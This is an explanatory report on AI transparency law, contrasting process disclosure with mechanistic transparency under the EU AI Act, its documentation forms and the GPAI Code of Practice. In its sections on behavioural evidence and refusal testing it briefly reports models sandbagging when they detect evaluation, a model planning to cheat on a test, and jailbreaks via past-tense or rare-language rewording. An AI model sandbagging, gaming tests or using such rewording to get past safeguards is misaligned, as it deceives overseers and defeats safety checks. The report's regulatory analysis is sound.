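# Process disclosure and mechanistic transparency in AI transparency law

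## How a model was made and how it works: two kinds of transparency

AI transparency laws require AI developers to disclose information about their models to regulators, other businesses or the public. The most recent laws, chiefly the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, cover the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The requirements vary, but they usually include a summary of the training data, a plan for managing severe risks, safety test results and a report when something goes wrong.

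A company could hand over all of these without being able to explain how its model arrives at a single answer. This report therefore uses two terms, neither of them statutory. Process disclosure is information about how a developer built, tested, secured and governed a model. Mechanistic transparency is insight into the internal computation by which a trained model produces its outputs. The word "transparency" covers both, so someone who hears that a law will make AI transparent cannot tell which to expect.

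### What training leaves behind

In conventional software, a programmer writes instructions, and a competent reader of the code can usually find the lines responsible for a result. Today's AI models instead rely on neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers with connections of varying strength between them. Training sets the model's numerical parameters, most of which are weights, the strengths of these connections. When someone types a question, the software converts the words into numbers and passes them through the layers. The values computed along the way, called activations, are new for each question, while the parameters stay fixed. Together, the parameters and activations are the model's internals.

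Training begins with parameters, or weights, that encode nothing useful. The network receives a passage of text and predicts the next word, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes how this first stage runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with further examples, rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests largely in this stage. They choose the data, the size of the network, the measure of error and the rewards, but nobody writes down what the model should do with a particular question. The model consists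 of weights that the optimisation has adjusted to do well on the examples.

A person can tell what a very small network computes by reading its numbers. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from the perceptron, a 1950s design that adds up its weighted inputs and returns 1 if the total passes a threshold. If a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. Anyone can see from the two weights and the threshold that it computes "and". If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it computes "or".

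Nothing like this works for a model with a trillion parameters. The developer has every parameter on file and can replay any calculation exactly, but a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 30,000 years to use each parameter once. Even finishing would not help much, and Creel's explanation of why is the most useful part of the paper for lawyers. Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Someone with the weights of an image classifier could trace every neuron's response to a new picture and predict the label, but would still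 lack functional transparency because they would not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed.

Creel adds in a footnote that machine learning involves two algorithms: the one that guides the learning and the one that the network learns. The learned algorithm produces the answers users receive. Developers wrote the algorithm that guides the learning, so they understand it fully and can describe it in as much detail as a law requires.

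Creel was writing about scientific computing, with networks far smaller than a modern chatbot's, but Bengio and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about large models. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, partly because these models spread information across many neurons, making it hard to isolate the part responsible for a behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, have located and even edited the components behind some behaviours, but their methods rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

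### What disclosure can cure

In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell separated three reasons why an outsider may fail to understand an algorithm. The owner may keep it secret, the outsider may lack the technical literacy to read it, or the algorithm may be opaque by nature, because optimisation over a vast number of dimensions does not yield the kind of reasons that people think in. A duty to disclose removes the secrecy. It does little for readers without technical training, who need an expert to interpret what the company releases, and it cannot remove the opacity that comes from the algorithm itself, because the company has no explanation to release.

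Process disclosure can reveal problems that a model's rules and code do not. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas (2018) add nonintuitiveness to Burrell's list of problems, meaning that a person may be able to read a model's rules and still not know whether they are sound. A lending model might, for example, mark down applicants who fill in forms late at night. Anyone could read that rule, but nobody could tell from it alone whether it reflects something real about credit risk or an accident of the data. Selbst and Barocas argue that to learn why the rules are what they are, one has to ask how the model was developed, including which options the developers considered and rejected. Creel gives a similar example. Some courts use software to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the scores often draw on past arrests. Where the police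 arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that disparity. An investigator could not discover this from the algorithm or the code, and would have to know how the data was collected.

The two kinds of transparency provide different information, and a regulator may need either. Some years ago, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, made a related distinction in their guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* notes that the guidance is not a statutory code of practice. A companion page, *What goes into an explanation?*, separates process-based explanations, which demonstrate that an organisation followed good governance in designing and using its system, from outcome-based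 explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision in everyday language.

Process-based explanation is close to process disclosure, but outcome-based explanation only partly overlaps with mechanistic transparency. The ICO applies its distinction to six types of explanation, and for several of them the outcome-based part doesn't cover how the model works. An outcome-based explanation about data lists the information that went into the decision, and one about responsibility tells the person how to ask for a human review. Only the "rationale" type covers how the model's components turn inputs into outputs, and for that type the ICO warns organisations that they need to know how their algorithm works. It is fair to demand this of a bank with a scoring formula, but that knowledge is lacking for large language models.

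Other writers separate the two kinds less clearly. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' report uses "institutional transparency" for what organisations publicly disclose and "algorithmic transparency" for how far people can know the factors behind an output, but training data appears under both. The German federal office for information security, the BSI, defines transparency as "the provision of information about the entire life cycle of an AI system". *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, adopts this definition to compare how much providers disclose. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, count model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside a model, as explainability tools. Yet *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found no information on explainability in any of the cards it examined. *An Evaluation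 Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), however, grades a law's documentation requirements and explainability methods separately, so a law can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Evidence from behaviour

Behavioural evidence is a third kind of information, between the paperwork and the model's internals. People gather it by giving a model inputs and observing its outputs, without examining how the model works inside. Test scores are the main example. Unlike a company's risk plan, they concern the model itself, but they only record what the model did and don't explain why it did it.

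*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access for auditors, which correspond closely to behaviour, internals and process. "Black-box access" means querying a system and seeing its outputs. "White-box access" adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if a number inside the model shifted slightly. "Outside-the-box access" covers documentation, code, data and the findings of internal evaluations. The paper concludes that an auditor with white-box and outside-the-box access can scrutinise a system far more thoroughly than one who can only query it.

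Behavioural evidence is useful because it is concrete. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields facts about the specific system being audited, whatever its inner design. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Later evidence undermines that guarantee. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. A test result holds only for the inputs and conditions tested, and any broader claim is an inference.

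Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The network generates this text word by word from its parameters and activations, just as it generates the answer, so the reasoning needs explaining too. Bengio and colleagues write in their glossary that a model's chain of thought can "indicate how it arrived at its answer", but a faithful record of the computation and a plausible story that played no part in it could read identically. To tell them apart, a researcher has to do more than read the text, for instance by changing a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or by comparing the text with the activations. Until someone has shown that the text reflects the computation for that model and kind of task, a chain of thought should be classed as behavioural evidence. It may be excellent evidence of that kind. If a model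 writes out a plan to cheat on a test, its overseers can act on it whether or not the plan reflects the underlying computation.

### Three questions to ask of a legal duty

Using these categories, a reader can ask three questions about any duty in a transparency law. Which must the developer describe: its organisation, its data, the model's behaviour or the model's internal computation? Who receives the description? Could the developer fully comply without examining the model's internals?

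Who receives a disclosure matters because the same document can be valuable to one reader and worthless to another. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Of the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of the users. The researchers recruited the policy group mainly through their own networks, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but the gap between builders and users is wide. More technical detail would not necessarily close it, since a full account of a model's internals, if one existed, would be for specialists. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's recent draft guidance on automated decisions tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical"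 explanations because they confuse people.

The answer to the last question depends on the words "in full." A developer may choose to include an interpretability study in a safety report, and some do such work anyway. The duty requires mechanistic transparency only if the report would be incomplete without it.

Access to a model's parameters shows why it is not enough to ask what a duty describes. Suppose a law required companies to give a regulator their models' weights. The duty would concern the models' internals, but a company could comply by copying a file that none of its staff understood. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, object to this slide from being able to see a system to knowing how it works. Having the weights would still help the regulator begin to analyse the model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out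 in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which outsiders do not have for proprietary models.

### One refusal, four sources of information

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell someone how to make a chemical weapon. A safety official wants to know whether it will still refuse when the next person words the question differently. The official might have four pieces of information.

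A summary of the training data describes what went into the model, and the developer can write all of it from its data records. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing material from the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. If the summary shows that the developer removed the relevant chemistry, the model might give away little of use when it fails to refuse. A list of the broad kinds of sources would not show whether the developer had removed it, and no summary of data can establish how firmly later training fixed the habit of refusing.

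The official learns from the developer's safety framework what the company has committed to do. The company may have promised to test whether each new model can help with chemical weapons, and to hold back any model that passes a certain threshold. It may also run a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user. This filter could matter more to public safety than the model's refusal does, since it is a second barrier. But the framework describes an organisation, and the company can write it before the model exists. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still release a model whose refusals fail against a trick that nobody tested.

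Testers can measure how reliably a model refuses dangerous questions without examining its internals. Suppose a model declined all of 1,000 dangerous questions that testers drew at random from a large pool. If it would answer a fraction *p* of the pool, the chance of it declining all 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than roughly three in a thousand of the questions in that pool. This is strong evidence about the pool, but a person who wants a dangerous answer does not choose questions at random and keeps rewording them until one works. Bengio and colleagues recount that researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and by asking in a language that was rare in the training data. If the pool held only present-tense English questions, the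 score does not show whether either method would work.

Only an analysis of internals addresses why the model refused. A researcher might record the activations while the model processes many versions of the question, along with harmless questions about chemistry, and look for a pattern that accompanies refusal. Because a pattern can accompany a refusal without causing it, the researcher would then suppress the pattern to see whether the refusals stop, and add it to harmless questions to see whether refusals begin. If the pattern tracks the danger of the substance however the user words the request, rewording should not get past the refusal. If it instead tracks a few phrases common in the training examples, the official can predict which rewordings will work before anyone tries them. Orgad and colleagues point out more generally that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain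 where they come from. The analysis could still be wrong, because the researcher may have found only one of several routes to refusal or left out something important when simplifying. To check it, the official would need someone with access to the parameters and activations, which for a proprietary model usually means asking the developer.

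## What the EU AI Act requires of every general-purpose model

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, and the duties apply even if it has no office in Europe.

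The consolidated text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but the consolidated text shows no change to Article 53. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks.

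### Documents for authorities and for other companies

The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of ...". The AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these providers) and the national authorities that enforce the Act see it only if they request it. *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, design, training data, computing power and energy consumption.

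Companies that build on the model get a separate set of documents. For example, a software firm that builds a tool for sorting job applications on someone else's language model has its own duties under the Act, and it cannot meet them if it knows nothing about the model. The provider must therefore give the firm enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum list in *Annex XII* includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the licence and the origin of the training data, but not the training methods or the reasons for the design choices.

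Neither set is public. Anyone who obtains either one must follow the confidentiality rule in Article 78, which protects trade secrets and source code in particular (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). This removes a provider's best excuse for withholding information from the AI Office, although Oxford Law Blogs (2025) still lists trade-secret claims among the challenges for enforcement. Confidentiality also prevents independent researchers from checking what a provider has told the authorities.

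The documentation for authorities mainly describes the provider's choices and its data. The information for other companies is more about the model's behaviour, since a provider can learn a model's capabilities and limitations by testing it. Judging by the article's wording alone, a provider could produce both without examining the model's internals. The detailed requirements are set out in a form and might go further.

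### The Model Documentation Form

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the working group on transparency for the *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

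Signatories promise to have the documentation ready when they put a model on the market and to keep earlier versions until ten years after that date. They also promise to answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, if a company building on the model needs further information to understand or integrate it. The AI Office has to state the legal basis for any request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't oblige them to.

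The *Model Documentation Form*, an appendix to the transparency chapter, collects what the two annexes require for an ordinary model. Many of its fields take a tick, a date or a number, and fifteen take a description with a recommended length.

| Field | Recommended words | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | 100 | Yes | No |
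| Intended or prohibited uses | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Systems that can integrate the model | up to 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means for integration | 100 | No | Yes |
| Required hardware | 100 | No | Yes |
| Required software | 100 | No | Yes |
| Design specifications of the training process | 400 | Yes | No |
| Reasons for design choices | 200 | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 | Yes | No |
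| Scope and main characteristics of the data | 200 | Yes | No |
| Data curation | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources | 400 | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect biases in the data | 200 | Yes | No |
| Method of measuring energy use | 100 | Yes | No |
| Total | 3,020 | 2,720 | 1,120 |

Data takes up 1,400 of the 3,020 words, and the design of the model and its training takes up 720. The form's example answer for the architecture field is "a transformer architecture", which would be true of almost any chatbot because nearly all current language models use this network design. The 100 words on design specifications are meant to give "basic insight into how the model was designed", that is, into the designers' thinking.

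The 200-word explanation of design choices may be the most valuable part of the form. It could record some of the rejected options that Selbst and Barocas thought people should ask about. But it is process disclosure, and companies building on the model don't receive it.

The numerical fields are similar. The AI Office gets the parameter count to two significant figures, such as 73 billion, while national authorities and other companies get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion, but neither describes what the parameters do.

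The form has no field for test results, although Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the required documentation. Annex XI mentions evaluation results only in its second part, which applies to models with systemic risk. The annex is a minimum, so the AI Office could still ask providers of other models for their results under Article 53. A provider that only completes the form gives the authorities very little evidence of how its model behaves.

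### "The relevance of different parameters"

In the form's field on training, the provider should describe "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable", and Annex XI contains almost the same words. This phrase comes closer to a model's internals than anything else in the form. How much the wording requires depends on what "parameters" means.

The "parameters" could be the numbers adjusted during training. Annex XI uses the word in that sense when it requires the "number of parameters", and so does Article 53 when it refers to "parameters, including the weights". Lawyers normally presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a law. If "parameters" does, the provider has to explain what different weights, or groups of weights, contribute to the model's outputs, which would be mechanistic transparency. Nobody can explain more than fragments of a large language model this way.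 A provider would have to hand over whatever its interpretability researchers had found, or argue that the words "as applicable" excused it.

The parameters could instead be the settings that engineers choose for training, such as how many times to pass over the data or how far to shift the weights at each step. Engineers usually call these hyperparameters, though some just call them parameters. The context favours this reading, because engineers don't design the individual weights, and the phrase appears in a passage on design specifications, right after what the model "is designed to optimise for".

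The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" probably came from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the documentation for such systems, requires this information along with the system's "general logic" and "main classification choices". A bank with a simple scoring formula can supply all of this, including how much each factor counts. Annex XI omits the general logic and the classification choices and adds "as applicable", which suggests that the drafters expected the requirement to fit general-purpose models less well.

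The form's sample answer is the best evidence for the second reading. It lists random starting weights, an optimisation algorithm called Adam, one pass over a large body of text to learn next-word prediction, and ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. The only weights it mentions are the starting ones, which encode nothing. Every detail is a setting or a step in the training procedure, and a developer could write the whole answer before training the model.

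The example is 78 words long and the field allows 400, so the example may not show everything a provider should include. But those 400 words also have to cover the training stages, the techniques and the main design choices, which leaves little space to describe billions of weights. A provider that lists its training settings has good grounds to think it has complied. It can't be certain, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a court would interpret the annex rather than the form.

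### Who needs a good understanding of the model

The Commission has at times seemed to expect more. Its questions and answers on the Act, around the time of the code's first draft, called it crucial for providers to "possess" a good understanding of their models. Taken alone, this seems to require developers to know how their models work.

The European Commission later changed the verb to "ensure." In a version of its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that followed the code's third draft, providers have to ensure a good understanding of the models along the value chain, so that other companies can integrate them and meet their own duties. This wording is closer to the law. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, companies that build on a model need a good understanding of it, and Article 53 specifies that they should understand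 its capabilities and limitations.

A haulage firm can understand a lorry in that sense if it knows the maximum load, range and braking distance, even if nobody there can explain the engine. The earlier wording was never binding, so it does not show that the Act obliges developers to understand their models' internals.

### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. A news publisher might do so with a machine-readable notice on its website. Article 53 requires providers to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting these reservations with state-of-the-art technology.

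The duty concerns how a provider collects data. The provider doesn't have to publish the policy or send it to anyone, although its public summary of training content must describe the measures for respecting reservations. A provider's lawyers and data engineers could fulfil the duty without knowing anything about the finished model.

### The public summary of training content

The training-content summary is the only one of the four duties that requires publication. It is meant to help people enforce their rights, above all copyright holders but also those whose personal data went into training. Recital 107 of the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the template that every provider has to use, which covers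 data from all stages of training, including post-training.

How much the provider must reveal depends on where the data came from. It must name and link to each "large" public dataset, one that makes up more than 3% of the public-dataset material of its kind, such as text or images. A provider that used ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from public text datasets would have to name any dataset above 300 billion tokens and could describe the others in general terms. At most 33 text datasets can exceed the threshold.

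The requirements for private data are looser. A provider that has licensed material from rightsholders ticks a box to say so and indicates whether the material is text, images, audio or video. It doesn't have to name the licensors, because the Commission reasoned that they already know about their own agreements. The provider names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.

For material scraped from the web, the provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages automatically), describe how they treated paywalls and requests not to crawl, and give the dates of collection. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Each entry is a site name, such as "example.com", and does not show which pages or works the provider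 used. The owner of an unlisted domain can ask whether the provider used its content, and the Commission recommends that the provider answer but does not require it to.

The provider must also state whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which AI models generated any synthetic training data. It reports the total amount of each kind of data in one of three broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference. The template does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the Commission deliberately let them keep their exact data curation and training methods secret.

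These gaps limit what anyone can infer about a model's behaviour. Two developers could weight their sources differently or reward different answers and still publish identical summaries, and only one of their models might refuse to help with a chemical weapon. The summaries also would not show whether either developer had removed the relevant chemistry from its training data. Much of that chemistry is legal to publish, while the template's section on filtering covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material, and excludes other choices about which data to use.

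More detail about the data would help copyright holders and might help a researcher predict what information a model contains, but it would not describe the algorithm the network learned. A provider could fill in most of the template before training begins, and a section on the overall amounts and types of data explicitly covers the data as it stands at that point.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a framework for assessing whether a provider's summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and comprehensible. The framework has 242 metrics, 46 of them for scraped data, and the researchers tried it on the five summaries they had found by 12 January 2026. A summary with a perfect score would describe the training data very well.

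The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, a provider that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book or photograph was in the data.

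### Open-source models

A provider does not have to prepare either set of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public training-content summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The exemption is the only part of Article 53 that gives a provider a reason to expose a model's internals. Anyone can download an exempt model's weights, run it and record its activations, so outside researchers get the access they need for interpretability work. The provider does not have to explain the weights or even to have studied them. In return for publishing them, it may withhold its training methods and the reasons for its design choices, which researchers might never be able to reconstruct from the weights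 alone.

### The interpretability clause that Parliament adopted in 2023

The final Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be interpretable, but an earlier version would have. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). One amendment added an Article 28b on "foundation models", Parliament's term at the time for large models with many applications. It would have required providers to design and develop each model to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. Corrigibility means, roughly, how readily people can correct a system.

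The amendments then went into negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a set of recommendations dated 11 September 2023, Microsoft asked the negotiators to delete predictability and interpretability from the list. It argued that both depend heavily on application developers' decisions and are therefore outside the model provider's control.

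This argument has some force if interpretability means how easily users can understand an application's outputs, but it is weak if the word refers to the model's internals. The model provider controls the architecture and training, and a company that uses the model over the internet usually cannot see the weights.

The negotiators did drop interpretability, but not necessarily because Microsoft asked them to. Microsoft also asked them to remove the public summary of copyrighted training data, and they kept that duty and extended it. Parliament had wanted providers of generative AI to summarize the copyrighted material they trained on, whereas the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to summarize all its training content.

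The position the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March 2024 replaced its amendments of June 2023. Article 53 kept documentation duties from the old Article 28b but none of its six design aims. Two of those aims, safety and cybersecurity, returned as duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Annex XI replaced a requirement to reduce energy use with one to report the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

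It is hard to know how much the interpretability clause would have achieved. Parliament's text did not define "interpretability" and required only "appropriate" levels of it in light of the state of the art, which was not far advanced in 2023. It also did not specify to whom a provider should report the result. The clause listed model evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing as example methods of assessment, so a provider might have tried to comply with behavioural tests alone. But assessing whether a model's computation is interpretable requires trying to interpret it. If regulators had read the clause in that technical sense, a provider that had never examined its model's internals could not have fully complied with it, though such a provider can comply with Article 53.

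## What the EU code of practice adds for the most advanced models

Providers of the most advanced models have duties beyond those in Article 53, even though Parliament's interpretability clause never became law. These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who drafted the detailed rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

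Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model to identify and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure, according to a summary by Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025). None of these four duties refers to how the model computes its outputs. But the article is short and doesn't settle how much testing is enough, so a duty to study the model's internals could still be in the detail, most of which is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025.

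### What a company gets by signing

According to the European Commission, a signatory of the voluntary code can withdraw at any time. A company that follows the code has a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance in some other way. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, the presumption that a company complies with the Act comes from following a European harmonised standard, not the code. CSET and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) both overstate the code's benefit by describing it as a presumption of compliance.

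Most of the best-known developers signed the code, but Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not. Article 55 still applies to Meta if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, and Meta would then have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". CSET expects the code to indicate how much depth and rigour the Commission will want even from companies that did not sign.

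### The Framework

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which is a company-wide plan rather than a description of one model. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company sets measurable capability tiers, including at least one its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reassesses the plan at least once a year.

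METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a plan might look like. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer. Its example tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would need strong protection against theft of the weights before developing a model that capable. Before release, it would also need identity checks on customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. Testers can tell from a model's outputs whether it has reached the tier. As a fallback, a company that has to build models whose reasoning people cannot read should develop interpretability methods to monitor them.

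The Framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for managing risk. The code separates the people who oversee risk management, manage the risks, support and monitor that work, and provide assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part of the code and includes a detailed role-allocation checklist that a company could complete without running a model.

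### The Model Report

The Model Report covers a particular model, and the company must give it to the AI Office by the time that model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risk. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is due to release a more capable model in less than a month.

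The report opens with a "high-level description" of the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, and of how the company trained it. The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything). *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that this specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the safeguards are appropriate. On that reading, it should include any detail that could significantly affect the risk, such as whether a model that refuses to help make bombs may still give general information about them. An official worried about chemical weapons would learn what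 the company wants the model to refuse, but not whether training made the model behave that way.

The core of the report is the company's justification for releasing the model. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, what foreseeable conditions would make its argument fail, and how it made the decision.

The company must support this argument with all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. It must explain how it ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. These results give the AI Office much more behavioural evidence than the Model Documentation Form, which has no field for test results.

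The company also attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can see from five samples what a test was like, but five are too few to check the score. If a model gave dangerous answers to 10% of the questions, there is about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five samples would include none of them. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must then supply a "sufficiently large number".

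These results may not show some important choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that a safety claim depends on decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly right for signatories, because Measure 10.1 of the code requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and, where they rely on a particular method to meet the code, to record why they chose it. The AI Office can request these records, but it still has to know which decisions to ask about.

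Under the same measure, the AI Office can request a detailed description of the model's architecture, which should go well beyond the 20 words recommended in the form. But an architecture is the layout of the network before training sets the weights, so two models with identical architectures could refuse different questions.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. CSET criticises this limit for making it harder for outsiders to scrutinise a company's safety practices.

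### Access to activations and gradients

Most of the chapter's requirements for a model's parameters are meant to restrict access to them. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased parameters, encrypt the files and limit who can reach them. These precautions are sensible because anyone who steals the parameters has a copy of the model. A few other passages encourage people to examine the model's internals.

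The most important provision is Appendix 3.4, which requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", access to its activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word before it picks one). The teams should also get the model's chains of thought and, as appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends adequate access to independent external evaluators. Signatories must involve these evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

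The extent of the duty depends on two definitions in the chapter's glossary. "Including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, which by itself would make access to activations compulsory. But "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A signatory therefore has to give access to the model's internals when the assessment requires it, but the code does not specify when that is.

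In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make this more concrete for external evaluators by matching each standard in the definition to a level of access.

| Standard in the code | Access to the model, in Charnock and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box: queries, chains of thought, versions without safety training, safety filters switched on or off |
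| State of the art | Grey-box: also further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities of output words |
| More innovative | White-box: also full access to activations and gradients |

Charnock and colleagues treat black-box access as the minimum under the code. They consider white-box access beyond the state of the art because external evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, likewise describes third parties' access to internals as "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only public information about what companies provide, and that others may read the code differently.

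The lowest standard is somewhat circular, because the code defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as the best methods. If none of them lets outsiders examine activations, such access will not become best practice. The AI Office could still argue that a particular risk assessment needs it, since "appropriate" also means necessary, but it would have to make that argument for each risk.

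The AI Office is still collecting views on related questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. One question is what access would be appropriate, and the examples include models used only internally, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, but not activations or gradients. The list is illustrative, and an evaluator with employee-like access might get activations and gradients anyway.

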